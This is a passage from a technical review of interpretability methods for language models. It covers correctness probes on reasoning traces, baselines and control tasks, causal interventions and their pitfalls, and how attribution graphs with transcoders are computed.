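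The probes' scores were also fairly well calibrated, so about 80% of the answers scored near 0.8 should be correct. The average gap between score and success rate ranged from 0.01 to 0.14.

A probe could also predict partway through a chunk whether the chunk's answer would be right. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, the probe's accuracy rose from about 65% a tenth of the way through to 79% at the end. But about 77% of the model's intermediate answers were correct, so always predicting "correct" would have been almost as accurate as the probe at its best. The probe's AUROC of 0.84 at the end of a chunk is better evidence, since always predicting "correct" would get 0.5.

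The researchers then used the probe to cut reasoning short, stopping at the first intermediate answer that scored above a threshold. On MATH, a threshold of 0.85 saved 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy only from 88.6% to 88.2%. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave an accuracy of about 82.5%, compared with 87.4% for the probe using the same number of tokens.

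Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether they are right but fail to use this information efficiently. The savings show that an outside program can decode the information and use it, but not that the model itself had it in a usable form. The probe learned which direction to read by training on thousands of answers that another model had marked right or wrong, and the reasoning model didn't have those marks.

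Some of the information a correctness probe uses may also be visible in the text. Subhnil and colleagues compared a probe on Qwen3 4B and 8B with a baseline that used eleven features of the text, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracked. At the end of a trace, the probe's AUROC was 0.81 for both models, against 0.78 and 0.77 for the baseline. The difference was statistically reliable but smaller than the 0.05 the researchers had required in advance.

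To see what kind of failure the probe catches, they also had the model continue several times from points along each wrong trace and counted how often it reached the right answer. In some traces, the chance of success disappeared at a particular step. With the 8B model, the probe still gave 81% of these traces at least a 50% chance of being correct. It did the same for 47% of the wrong traces from which the model could still have recovered at every point they checked. A probe with a different training design gave the first group lower scores than the second using the same activations, so the ordering depends on the probe's training.

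Finding the step at which a trace became unrecoverable was even harder. No single probe did better than a rule that always picked roughly the same place late in the trace. The labels came from only a few continuations per step, so the activations may contain information that this test could not detect.

### Checking every step

Ni and colleagues built a larger probe to judge individual steps as the model writes them. It projects the activations from all layers at each token to a smaller size, passes them through a few transformer layers, averages the results over the step, and outputs the probability that the step is correct. It has fewer than 10 million parameters, so it is still far smaller than process reward models, which are language models trained to grade reasoning. They trained it on about 32,000 solutions to mathematics problems. Either DeepSeek-R1 or the model under study labelled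 the steps, with access to the true answer.

Incorrect steps are rare, so the researchers report the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a probe finds most of the wrong steps with few false alarms. Random guessing scores roughly the proportion of steps that are wrong. The table compares the average score of the best probe, or the only one tested, with that of the best process reward model.

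| Model | Task | Guessing | Best process reward model | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, step-by-step mode | Mathematics | 0.129 | 0.514 | 0.498 |
| Qwen3-8B, step-by-step mode | Planning and general knowledge | 0.368 | 0.595 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking mode | Mathematics | not reported | 0.748 | 0.631 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking mode | Planning and general knowledge | not reported | 0.532 | 0.558 |

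The probe had an advantage on planning and general knowledge even though it had trained only on mathematics. In thinking mode, where the model writes freely, the probe's weak average in mathematics comes from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. It scored 0.535 there, while the best reward model scored 0.930. On the other two mathematics sets, the probe did slightly better than the reward models.

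Combining the probe with a reward model improved step detection further, so the two seem to use partly different evidence. Ni and colleagues interpret the probe's contribution as the model's confidence in its own reasoning. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that the activations contain signs of error, because a probe with transformer layers can combine information across tokens in ways the model itself may not.

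### Following a probe across the whole trace

Running a probe at every token produces a curve called a probe trajectory. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) studied these trajectories in seven open-weight reasoning models, using probes that predicted whether the final response would be harmful or whether a mathematical answer would be wrong.

A probe that reads one token at a time gives an unstable curve. Its output changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes that large are more likely to reflect differences between kinds of token than a model repeatedly changing its mind. The researchers therefore combined each activation with all the earlier ones. If zᵢ is the probe's internal vector for token i, the reading at token t uses

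z̄ₜ = max of zᵢ over all i ≤ t

with the maximum taken separately for each entry. This made the curve smoother and the predictions better. For harmful responses, the average AUROC was 0.925 with the maximum, 0.913 with a running average, and 0.720 with the last token alone.

The smoothing also means that an entry of z̄ₜ never falls, so a flat stretch of the curve doesn't show that the model is still representing whatever produced it. The final classification step can lower the probability as well as raise it, but only when an entry reaches a new maximum.

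Chrabąszcz and colleagues next trained a second classifier on features of the curve, including its trend, volatility and final level. This helped most where the original probe was weak. In the 34 tests of harmfulness where the probe's AUROC was below 0.70, the second classifier raised AUROC by 0.217 on average. The curve's final level mattered most for detecting harmful responses, and its volatility for detecting mathematical errors.

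Mathematical errors were harder to predict. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.76 on MATH and from 0.31 to 0.76 on GSM8K, where answers in the wrong format counted as errors. The trajectory classifier nearly reached its best performance after 5% of the reasoning. The curve would be expected to plateau this early if it mainly reflected the difficulty of the problem, as in Bulut's experiment. For harmful responses, predictions kept improving as the model wrote more, so the reasoning added information about what the model would do.

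### Transfer to other tasks and models

A probe that works only on the dataset it was trained on may have learned something specific to that dataset. For example, *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) found that probes that seemed to identify types of reasoning were identifying task format. Zhang and colleagues tested transfer by training a correctness probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on one dataset and applying it to others. The table gives the AUROC. KnowLogic is a set of logic puzzles.

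| Trained on | Tested on GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH, and less well between mathematics and logic. The high score for the probe trained on KnowLogic and tested on AIME may be partly chance, since the AIME test had only 30 problems. Transfer hurt calibration more than ranking. On AIME, the average gap between a transferred probe's score and the actual success rate rose to 0.25–0.31, so a stopping threshold chosen on easier problems would not correspond to the same success rate there.

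Probes for factual questions have a similar limit. The direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found with trivia also predicted success on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, but not on GSM8K. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, had an AUROC of only 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. On a fourth they scored below 0.5, although a probe trained on that dataset reached 0.99 with an almost unrelated direction. Training probes on several datasets at once raised the scores by more than 20 points for most of the instruction-tuned models the paper highlights.

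Transfer also varies between models. A correctness probe in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) kept 81% of its advantage over guessing when applied to new datasets in Llama, but did worse than guessing in Gemma and Qwen. Probes for simpler targets may transfer more easily. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026), probes trained on GSM8K to predict how far the reasoning had progressed were more than 85% accurate on both MATH and a test of general knowledge.

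Moving a probe to another model usually fails, even when both models have the same shape, because each model learns its own directions during training. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which both have 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. Probes on trivia questions had an average AUROC of 0.966 on their own model and 0.480 on the other. The researchers then described each activation by its relation to the same model's activations for 300 reference texts. Probes trained on these descriptions reached 0.940 on the other model.

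*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) instead maps one model's activations onto another's using unlabelled text. Probes based on the difference between group averages transferred best, but a closer overall match between the two models' activations did not guarantee a better probe. Researchers therefore still need some labelled examples from the new model to check that a transferred probe works.

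## Testing whether a decoded state is real and used

A probe can have a high AUROC because it detects something simple, such as the length of an answer. Even if the probe decodes a real intermediate state, the model may not use that state to reach its answer. Researchers use baselines to rule out simple explanations for a high AUROC, and interventions to test whether the state affects the output.

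### Control tasks

A probe has parameters of its own, and with enough of them it can learn labels that have little to do with what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with random labels. To check a probe for parts of speech, for example, a researcher gives every distinct word a random part of speech and trains a second probe of the same design on these labels. "Cat" might always count as a verb. The second probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with which word. Barez and colleagues give the resulting measure as

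selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

A probe that scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so most of its accuracy could come from memorising.

Control labels should be chosen to test for the shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching a chain-of-thought state will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well using only position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, with an AUROC higher by an average of 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B, so they must have used information besides position.

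Random labels are an imperfect control. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74% on randomly labelled words. By that measure it was the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. An activation usually identifies the current word, so it can help a probe learn any label that depends only on that word.

### Text and output baselines

A probe can pass a control task and still add nothing to what a reader could learn from the text. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had models write conclusions to logic problems and trained probes to predict whether each conclusion was correct. They compared the probes with a classifier that saw only ten features of the written answer, including its length, format and completeness. On a 4-billion-parameter model, under the stricter of two standards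 for correctness, the text classifier had an AUROC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818. The models often failed by writing fragments, so wrong answers were easy to spot from the text.

Those labels came from two language models acting as judges. When the researchers instead counted an answer as correct if it contained the right keywords, the probe seemed to do about as well as the text features (0.856 against 0.870). A keyword label depends partly on the answer's wording, so any activation that reflects the wording will help predict the label.

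The researchers then designed a task in which the model's answer could not reveal the label. The model reads some premises and a candidate conclusion, and answers YES or NO. Half of the 1,200 candidates were valid, and the other half contained a single edit that made them invalid. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES every time, but a linear probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 on logical structures excluded from the probe's training.

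The model's output probabilities already contained most of this information. Let u be the unembedding row for YES minus the row for NO, and h the model's final activation. The difference between the two scores is

m = u · h

and the model prefers YES whenever m is above zero. All 1,200 values of m were positive, but they tended to be larger for valid conclusions, and m alone had an AUROC of 0.887. Moving the threshold from zero to a fitted value raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. The probe's advantage over m was 0.076 in this model and only 0.008 in Qwen3-8B. Part of the model's information about validity was missing from its output scores, but the main problem was a badly placed threshold.

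Some invalid conclusions might also sound implausible on their own. Villuri and colleagues checked this by training probes on activations from prompts without the premises. These probes scored 0.817, compared with 0.828 with the premises of another problem and 0.962 with the right premises. The right premises made the most difference for invalid conclusions that used the same words with the roles swapped, where the probe scored 0.592 without them and 0.915 with them. This is good evidence that, in these cases, the activations reflect the relation between the premises and the conclusion.

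#### Choosing the layer

The researchers also chose the probe's layer without using the test examples, through a procedure called nested selection. The outer loop sets aside one of the 30 logical structures for testing. The inner loop splits the other 29 into training and validation sets and picks the layer with the best validation score. The researchers test the probe on the structure set aside only after the layer is chosen. All 30 rounds picked layer 18, and the final score was within 0.001 of the score without nesting.

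Choosing the best-scoring layer inflates a probe's score more when the dataset is small. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, gave Qwen2.5-7B groups of physics problems that differed only in an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory. A probe predicted whether the detail would reduce the model's confidence in the correct answer. Its AUROC of 0.760 is probably a little too high, because it was the best result from 28 layers and was measured on only 135 groups.

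That probe beat a classifier based on the words of the prompt by 0.11. It beat a classifier based only on entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its next-token probabilities, by 0.033. The 95% interval for this second difference runs from −0.074 to 0.141, so the activations may add no predictive information beyond entropy, which a comparison with the weaker word-based classifier alone would not have shown.

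### Matched formats

A baseline helps only if the experiment separates the property of interest from simpler ones. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, each intended to represent one type of reasoning: deduction, induction or abduction (inference to the best explanation). A linear probe on layer 32 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each type came from a single benchmark, and a probe trained to identify the benchmark also scored 100%.

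The study then predicted each activation from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length, and subtracted the prediction from the activation. The probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance.

This drop shows that the original probe was not evidence of distinct reasoning modes, but it does not show that the model lacks them. The benchmark determines the label, so the subtraction removes the average difference between the three types of reasoning, whatever caused it. It would have removed a genuine representation of deduction too. The paper acknowledges in its limitations that the method may remove real signal.

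A fairer test would give every type of question the same layout, number of options and vocabulary. Matching only one of these is not enough. The probe was still almost perfect when the study included only the two benchmarks with four options per question, presumably because their subjects and wording still differed.

### Reading an option the model did not choose

*Before the Choice* tested whether a probe could decode information about an alternative that never appears in a model's answer. Gemma 4 31B read a description of two routes through a series of states and chose route A or B. Just before the answer, the probe had to identify the second state on the route the model did not choose, and it had to be right on both of two matched versions of the problem.

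The probe succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs, compared with 2.8% expected from independent guessing and 19.5% for a baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice. The test was preregistered and used data that the study had kept sealed until then, so the probe's failure to beat the baseline is reliable. But this failure is weak evidence about the model, because later checks showed that the same kind of probe could not identify even states named explicitly in the prompt.

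An improved probe identified the unchosen state in 68.8% of pairs. But only two states could occupy that position, one on each route. A control that found the state on the chosen route and then picked the other one was right in 81.8% of pairs, so the probe could have reached its score without any information specific to the unchosen route.

To rule out elimination, the study built pairs of problems in which the chosen route stayed the same but a different state continued the unchosen route. The representations of the candidate states were also identical within each pair. On these pairs, the probe's accuracy was 52.1%, compared with 50% for guessing (p = 0.18).

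This null result is more informative than the earlier one because the probe passed two positive controls, which are tests on information it should be able to find. It picked a state on the chosen route out of twelve candidates with 88.6% accuracy and identified how the chosen route continued with 75.6% accuracy. The activations may still encode the unchosen route in a form this probe can't detect.

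### Changing the state

Researchers test whether a model uses a state by changing that state and observing the output. Let h be an activation, v a direction of length 1, and h · v the amount of h along v. The table applies the three standard interventions to h = (2, 1) with v = (0.6, 0.8), so h · v = 2. The source activation, s = (3, 4), comes from another run.

| Intervention | New activation | Result in the example |
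|---|---|---|
| Ablation | h − (h · v)v | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Patching along v | h + (s · v − h · v)v | (3.8, 3.4) |
| Steering with strength α = 1 | h + αv | (2.6, 1.8) |

Ablation tests whether the model needs the information along v. Zero may be an unusual value for h · v, so some researchers replace h · v with its average over many texts instead. Patching tests whether the content matters, as in the example with Dallas and Oakland. The swap of "spider" for "ant" with a Jacobian lens is similar to patching but needs no second run. Steering tests whether adding more of the direction changes the output as expected. Researchers can also ablate or patch a whole activation or the output of a single attention head.

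Any large enough change to an activation will affect the output, so these experiments need controls. The most common is to repeat the intervention with N random directions of the same length. If k of them have at least as large an effect as the chosen direction, the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (N + 1)

In the study of reasoning modes, steering towards a different mode corrected 40.0% of the model's wrong answers, compared with an average of 31.7% for random directions. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well, so p = 6/21 = 0.286. The test used at most 15 questions, so it could have missed a moderate effect. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), which steers answers that may be fixed before the reasoning begins, uses directions orthogonal to the probe's as a similar control.

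Random directions can be a weak control, because most of them may have little effect on later layers. A direction that represents an unrelated concept is a stronger control. Researchers should also measure general damage, for example by checking whether the model still writes coherent text and answers unrelated questions.

A dose curve plots the effect against α. An effect that grows steadily from small doses is more convincing than one that appears only when the text is already becoming incoherent. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) divides α by the median length of the activations at the layer, which makes doses easier to compare between layers and models.

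#### A knockout with several controls

Mishra and colleagues used many of these controls when they disabled four attention heads in layer 16 of Qwen2.5-7B. They chose 20 groups of physics problems in which an irrelevant number strongly reduced the model's confidence in the correct answer. Recovery is the share of the lost confidence that disabling the heads restored (0 is none, 1 is all).

| Intervention | Average recovery |
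|---|---|
| Disable the four heads | 1.870 |
| Random changes of equal size at the same place | 0.021 |
| The same knockout at another layer | 0.374 |
| Insert activations from an unrelated problem | −0.037 |
| Insert activations from a problem with the same answer | 0.405 |
| Insert activations from a problem whose irrelevant number had little effect | 0.590 |

Accuracy on 40 other groups of problems hardly changed, from 70.0% to 71.3%, so the heads specifically affect the model's sensitivity to irrelevant numbers. But a recovery of 1.870 means that the model became more confident with the distracting number than with the original one, so the knockout did more than remove an unwanted influence. The same procedure had no reliable effect in Llama 3.1 8B or in a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

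The effect of the heads doesn't show that the model uses the direction the probe reads. Adding the probe's direction to problems with little sensitivity raised their sensitivity, but even at twice the probe's usual scale, only 37% of them crossed the threshold for counting as sensitive.

### An error signal with no demonstrated effect

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested both whether a signal contains information beyond the text and whether changing it affects the model. They trained a logistic regression probe on Qwen2.5-3B's activations to predict whether a solution to a mathematics problem would end in a wrong answer. After the first step of the solution, the probe had an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.590 for a classifier based on the words of that step. The model's stated confidence differed little between wrong and correct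 solutions, averaging 4.55 and 4.87 out of 5 respectively.

The activations probably contain information that the text doesn't make obvious, but how much is uncertain. The text classifier used only word frequencies, so it could easily miss a faulty equation that a stronger reader would notice. The 95% interval for the probe's AUROC is also wide, from 0.634 to 0.840.

Problem difficulty may account for some of the signal, as it did for Bulut's probe after four tokens. Yuan and colleagues compared several solutions to the same problem and found that wrong solutions had a higher average error score (0.481) than correct ones (0.278). They report this for whole solutions, not for the first step. They found no such difference in a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but only 14 problems there had both correct and wrong solutions.

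To test for a causal effect, the researchers reduced the error signal while the model wrote. With w for the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, they used

h′ = h − α(h · w)w

This leaves (1 − α) times the original amount along w. Setting α = 1 removes the signal, and α = 8 reverses it and makes it seven times as large. Accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B started at 53%, never rose above 56%, and fell to 47% at α = 8. In Qwen2.5-7B it started at 60% and reached 64% at most.

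The researchers also patched activations from correct solutions into new attempts at the same problem. Replacing the activations outright reduced the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to 35%, and blending the old and new ones equally reduced it to 0%. They conclude that the signal is diagnostic rather than causal.

None of the interventions reliably fixes errors, but these experiments are too weak to show that the model ignores the error signal. Two solutions to the same problem differ in wording and in where each quantity appears, and patching whole activations transfers these differences along with the signal. The drop to 0% indicates that the patch broke the model's computation, so the patch can't isolate the signal's effect.

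In the patching experiment on the 7B model, accuracy rose from 33% to 47% when the researchers subtracted the error direction. The rounded figures would fit a sample as small as 15, which would mean correct answers rose from five to seven. That could easily be chance, but a test that small could also miss a real effect. The researchers did not compare the error direction with random ones.

Accuracy may also be the wrong measure. A model that uses an error signal might use it to go back and check its work, in which case removing the signal would leave more mistakes uncorrected and lower accuracy. A better experiment would strengthen and weaken the signal and count how often the model backtracks.

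#### Predicting an error without causing it

Yuan and colleagues compare the probe to a thermometer, which can reveal a fever but not cure it. A signal can predict errors without affecting them if both have the same cause. Suppose a model sometimes misreads "twice as many" as "two more". This misreading always leads to a wrong equation and a signal along the direction that the probe measures, and only this misreading produces the signal. The probe then predicts the error perfectly. But if no later layer uses the signal, removing it leaves the equation just as wrong. To fix the equation, a researcher would have to change the representation of the quantities themselves.

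In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a model small enough to search thoroughly. They trained a transformer with 3 million parameters to combine numbers to reach a target, writing out each operation and backtracking from dead ends. By the end of a trace, linear probes predicted with an AUROC of about 0.94 whether the final answer would be correct.

The researchers then steered the model with three kinds of vector: probe directions, differences between group averages, and vectors optimised to make a correct answer more likely. They varied the component and position they steered, and the strength of the steering. In the tests on attention heads, no setting corrected more than 5 of 256 answers, and the settings that corrected five also made three or four correct answers wrong. The vectors did change the length of the traces and how often the model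 backtracked.

The failure of the optimised vectors suggests the problem goes beyond finding the right probe direction. Adding the same vector to every problem can't easily supply the next move, because each problem needs a different one. To make 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, the model can multiply 10 by 50 and subtract 75, but another target needs other operations. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for errors in medical answers. These results are evidence against using a fixed vector to improve reasoning, but a model may still use its representation of correctness in some other way.

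### Why a successful intervention can mislead

An intervention may produce an activation that the model would never produce on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with activations that lie within a circle. If the circle has radius 1 and is centred at zero, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural activations. Replacing the second number in (1, 0) with the second number in (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Grant and colleagues found that three common methods, including patching along the difference between group averages, shifted activations away from their natural distribution.

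Altering a model's activations can produce values that don't occur in ordinary runs. This is harmless if the unnatural part doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it activates a pathway that normally plays no role, because the model can then give the predicted answer for the wrong reason. Researchers can reduce the risk by comparing the altered activations with natural ones and preferring patches with realistic values to large steering vectors.

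*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how patching can activate a dormant pathway. In its toy network, an input x produces the activation (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second number plus the third. The second number is always 0, so the network passes x on through the third number alone.

Now take a run with x = 0 and patch in the value from a run with x = 1 along the direction

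v = (1, 1, 0) / √2

The source activation is (1, 0, 1), so its amount along v is 1/√2, and the patched activation is (0.5, 0.5, 0). The output is 2 × 0.5 + 0 = 1, the same as for an input of 1, even though the third number, which normally carries the information, is still 0. The patch used the first number, which has no effect on the output, to change the second, which normally stays constant.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in a language model that had to choose which of two names completed a sentence. Patching one direction in an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. Other researchers dispute that such effects are illusions. Makelov and colleagues consider patches to the residual stream less prone to such illusions.

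Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing any trained direction with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. Let G be the effect of the whole patch, e the effect of the direction, and r the effect of everything at right angles to it. When the changes are small,

G ≈ e + r

If e = 3 and G = 1, then r is about −2, which means the rest of the activation partly cancels the direction's effect. Patching the direction alone leaves out this cancellation, so an effect larger than G isn't stronger evidence that the researcher has found what the model uses.

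Researchers often find such directions with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it gives a chosen output. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a direction trained this way to change the sentiment of a movie review had 2.98 times the effect of patching the whole final activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of the excess across the models they tested just by training the direction to match a target effect instead of rewarding larger effects.

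Some trained directions also had an effect where the whole patch had almost none. One produced about half the effect of changing the entire input. Tanyel and Ayvaz advise against treating such a result as evidence that the model uses that location. Their full check also patches the location with other parts of the text, because it may matter only in combination with them.

### Why a null result can mislead

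A model may compensate for the loss of a component. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that during factual recall, disabling one part of a network makes later parts contribute more. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found compensation for many attention heads across model sizes and families, although it was usually incomplete. A small effect after ablation can therefore mean that the component was unimportant or that other components took over. A large effect is also hard to interpret precisely, because it is measured in the altered network, including any compensation, rather than the intact one.

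Once a reasoning model has written "B = 5", ablating the representation of 5 at one position may have no effect, because the model can read the number again from the text at later positions. To avoid this, researchers can intervene before the model writes the value, or change the activations at every position that contains it.

The intervention may also target the wrong direction. A probe can learn any direction that separates its labels, and the model may use a different, correlated one. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) broke a truth probe's direction down into features and found that those most closely aligned with it were not necessarily the ones that changed the model's behavior. Considering how the features activated, as well as their alignment, identified more of the causally relevant ones.

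Finally, a null result may mean only that the experiment could not detect the effect. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a linear probe decoded a truth label perfectly, but steering along its direction had no consistent effect at doses up to 8.6% of the activations' median length. Without steering, the model never answered truthfully in these trials, so the experiment could detect only an increase in truthful answers. A null result deserves more weight if the same setup detects a known effect of a similar size.

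### A checklist for grading a claim

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, also distinguishes between weaker and stronger claims about what a network represents. The weakest is that a probe can find a signal correlated with a property, and the strongest is that steering reproduces what would have happened if that property had been different. The grades below add the controls that matter for language models. Each grade requires the evidence for the grades above it in the table.

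| Grade | Evidence needed | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Predictive | The probe beats guessing on new questions, with the layer chosen on other data | The activations correlate with the property |
| 2. Decodable beyond simpler cues | The probe beats control labels and strong text and output baselines; the property doesn't coincide with format, source or difficulty | The activations contain information about the property itself |
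| 3. Able to affect the output | Changing the state produces the specific output predicted; random and unrelated directions of equal size don't; the effect grows with the dose and the model otherwise works normally | This state can influence the answer |
| 4. Causally used | The altered activations stay close to natural ones; patching the whole activation also has an effect; a second method gives the same result | The model uses this state in ordinary runs |

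## How an attribution graph is built

An attribution graph helps researchers find states worth testing, whereas a patching experiment tests a state they already have in mind. For one prompt and one next token, the graph shows which features were active and an estimate of how much each contributed to later features and to the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *circuit-tracer* implements it for open-weight models.

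### Why transcoders replace the MLP layers

Dividing an output among its causes is simple only when their effects add, and in an MLP they don't. For example, a neuron that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, but 0 if either input falls to 0. Each input seems to account for the whole output, so the credit for one depends on the value of the other.

Neurons can also be hard to label, because many respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoder features are often easier to label but difficult to follow through an MLP. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that such a feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own non-linearity.

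A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the whole MLP. It takes the MLP's input h and computes

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. The matching row of W_enc is the direction the feature detects, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction it writes. The function f sets most entries of z to zero. The output ŷ approximates the MLP's true output y. The non-linear step now happens inside each feature, so the links between features can be linear, as the graph requires.

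The language model stays fixed during training. A typical loss for the transcoder is

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first part of the training objective rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes feature activity so that only a few features are active on any one token. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 features per layer for the Qwen3 models.

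#### One layer or many

A per-layer transcoder (PLT) reconstructs the output of one MLP. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) also reads from one layer, but its features can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. With xₗ for the residual stream that layer l reads, Eₗ for the matrix that detects features and Dₖ→ₗ for the matrix that carries features from layer k to layer l,

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

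ŷₗ = D₁→ₗ a₁ + D₂→ₗ a₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗ aₗ

JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Because all layers share the work of reconstruction, they have to train together. Ameisen and colleagues minimise

Σₗ ‖yₗ − ŷₗ‖² + λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖dₗᵢ‖ · aₗᵢ)

where dₗᵢ joins all the output vectors of feature i in layer l into one long vector, and λ and c are constants. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature costs about λ however strong it is. The penalty therefore roughly counts the active features, whereas the simpler penalty above also shrinks their activations.

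Cross-layer features shorten the paths in a graph. Models often strengthen the same information over several layers, and a PLT graph shows each of these layers as a separate step. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph contained a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The CLT graph replaced them with features in layer 1. For a capital-city analogy of this kind, the average path from the prompt to the output was 3.7 steps long with PLTs and 2.3 with a CLT.

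The shorter CLT graph may also misrepresent the model. In the PLT graph, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforced each other through later layers. The CLT graph does not show this interaction. If the model does work this way, counting the steps in a CLT graph will underestimate how many the model took.

### The local replacement model

Replacing the MLPs with transcoders gives a replacement model that can run by itself but only roughly matches the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on prompts where their 18-layer research model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model built with their largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) produced the same top token as the research model on half of these prompts. Errors build up because an error in one layer changes the input to the next.

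For a single prompt, the researchers can correct every transcoder reconstruction error. They run the original model, record what each MLP wrote at each token position, and subtract the transcoder's reconstruction. If the MLP wrote (3, 1) and the transcoder gives (2.6, 1.2), the error is (0.4, −0.2). They add this vector back as a constant, which appears in the graph as an error node. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the method doesn't explain where their values came from.

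Two non-linear operations still lie between the features. Layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a number that depends on the stream's size, and attention weights depend on products of queries and keys. The researchers freeze the divisor and the attention weights at the values they recorded. An attention head still carries information from one position to another, but the share it takes from each position is now constant.

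The result is the local replacement model. On this prompt, its activations and output match the original model's exactly, however good or bad the features are, because the error nodes correct any mismatch. Even a transcoder that always returned zero would give an exact match, since the error nodes would make up the whole difference. The local model can diverge from the original on other prompts, or on this one as soon as someone changes an activation.

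### Calculating an edge

Four kinds of node make up the graph: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate output tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = aₛ × (dₛᵀ J eₜ)

where aₛ is the source's activation, dₛ the direction it writes and eₜ the direction the target detects. The matrix J describes what happens to a vector on the way from the source to the target, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads.

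Suppose the source has an activation of 2 and writes (1, 0.5), and the target detects (0.6, 0.4). If both features are at the same position and nothing changes the vector between them, J is the identity map and the weight is

2 × (1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 2 × 0.8 = 1.6

Now suppose the source is at an earlier position, and the only route to the target is a head that gives that position an attention weight of 0.25 and copies the vector unchanged. The edge then has a weight of 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4. In a real model, J sums all such routes. For a cross-layer feature, the calculation also sums what the feature writes at each layer before the target.

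Apart from constant terms in the transcoder, the edges into a feature add up to its input before the non-linear step. If the target above also receives 0.7 from a second feature, −0.5 from a third and 0.3 from an error node, its total input is

1.6 + 0.7 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 2.1

In the local replacement model, each edge is exactly the amount that the source node contributes to the target node's input. It leaves out any effect the source has by changing attention weights, because the method holds those weights fixed.

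By default, *circuit-tracer* works back from the most likely next tokens, using as many as it needs to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten. The input direction for "Austin" is its row of the unembedding matrix minus the average row. Subtracting the average removes anything that would raise all tokens' scores equally, since that wouldn't change their probabilities. A user can also start from the difference between two tokens' scores to investigate why the model scored one answer above another.

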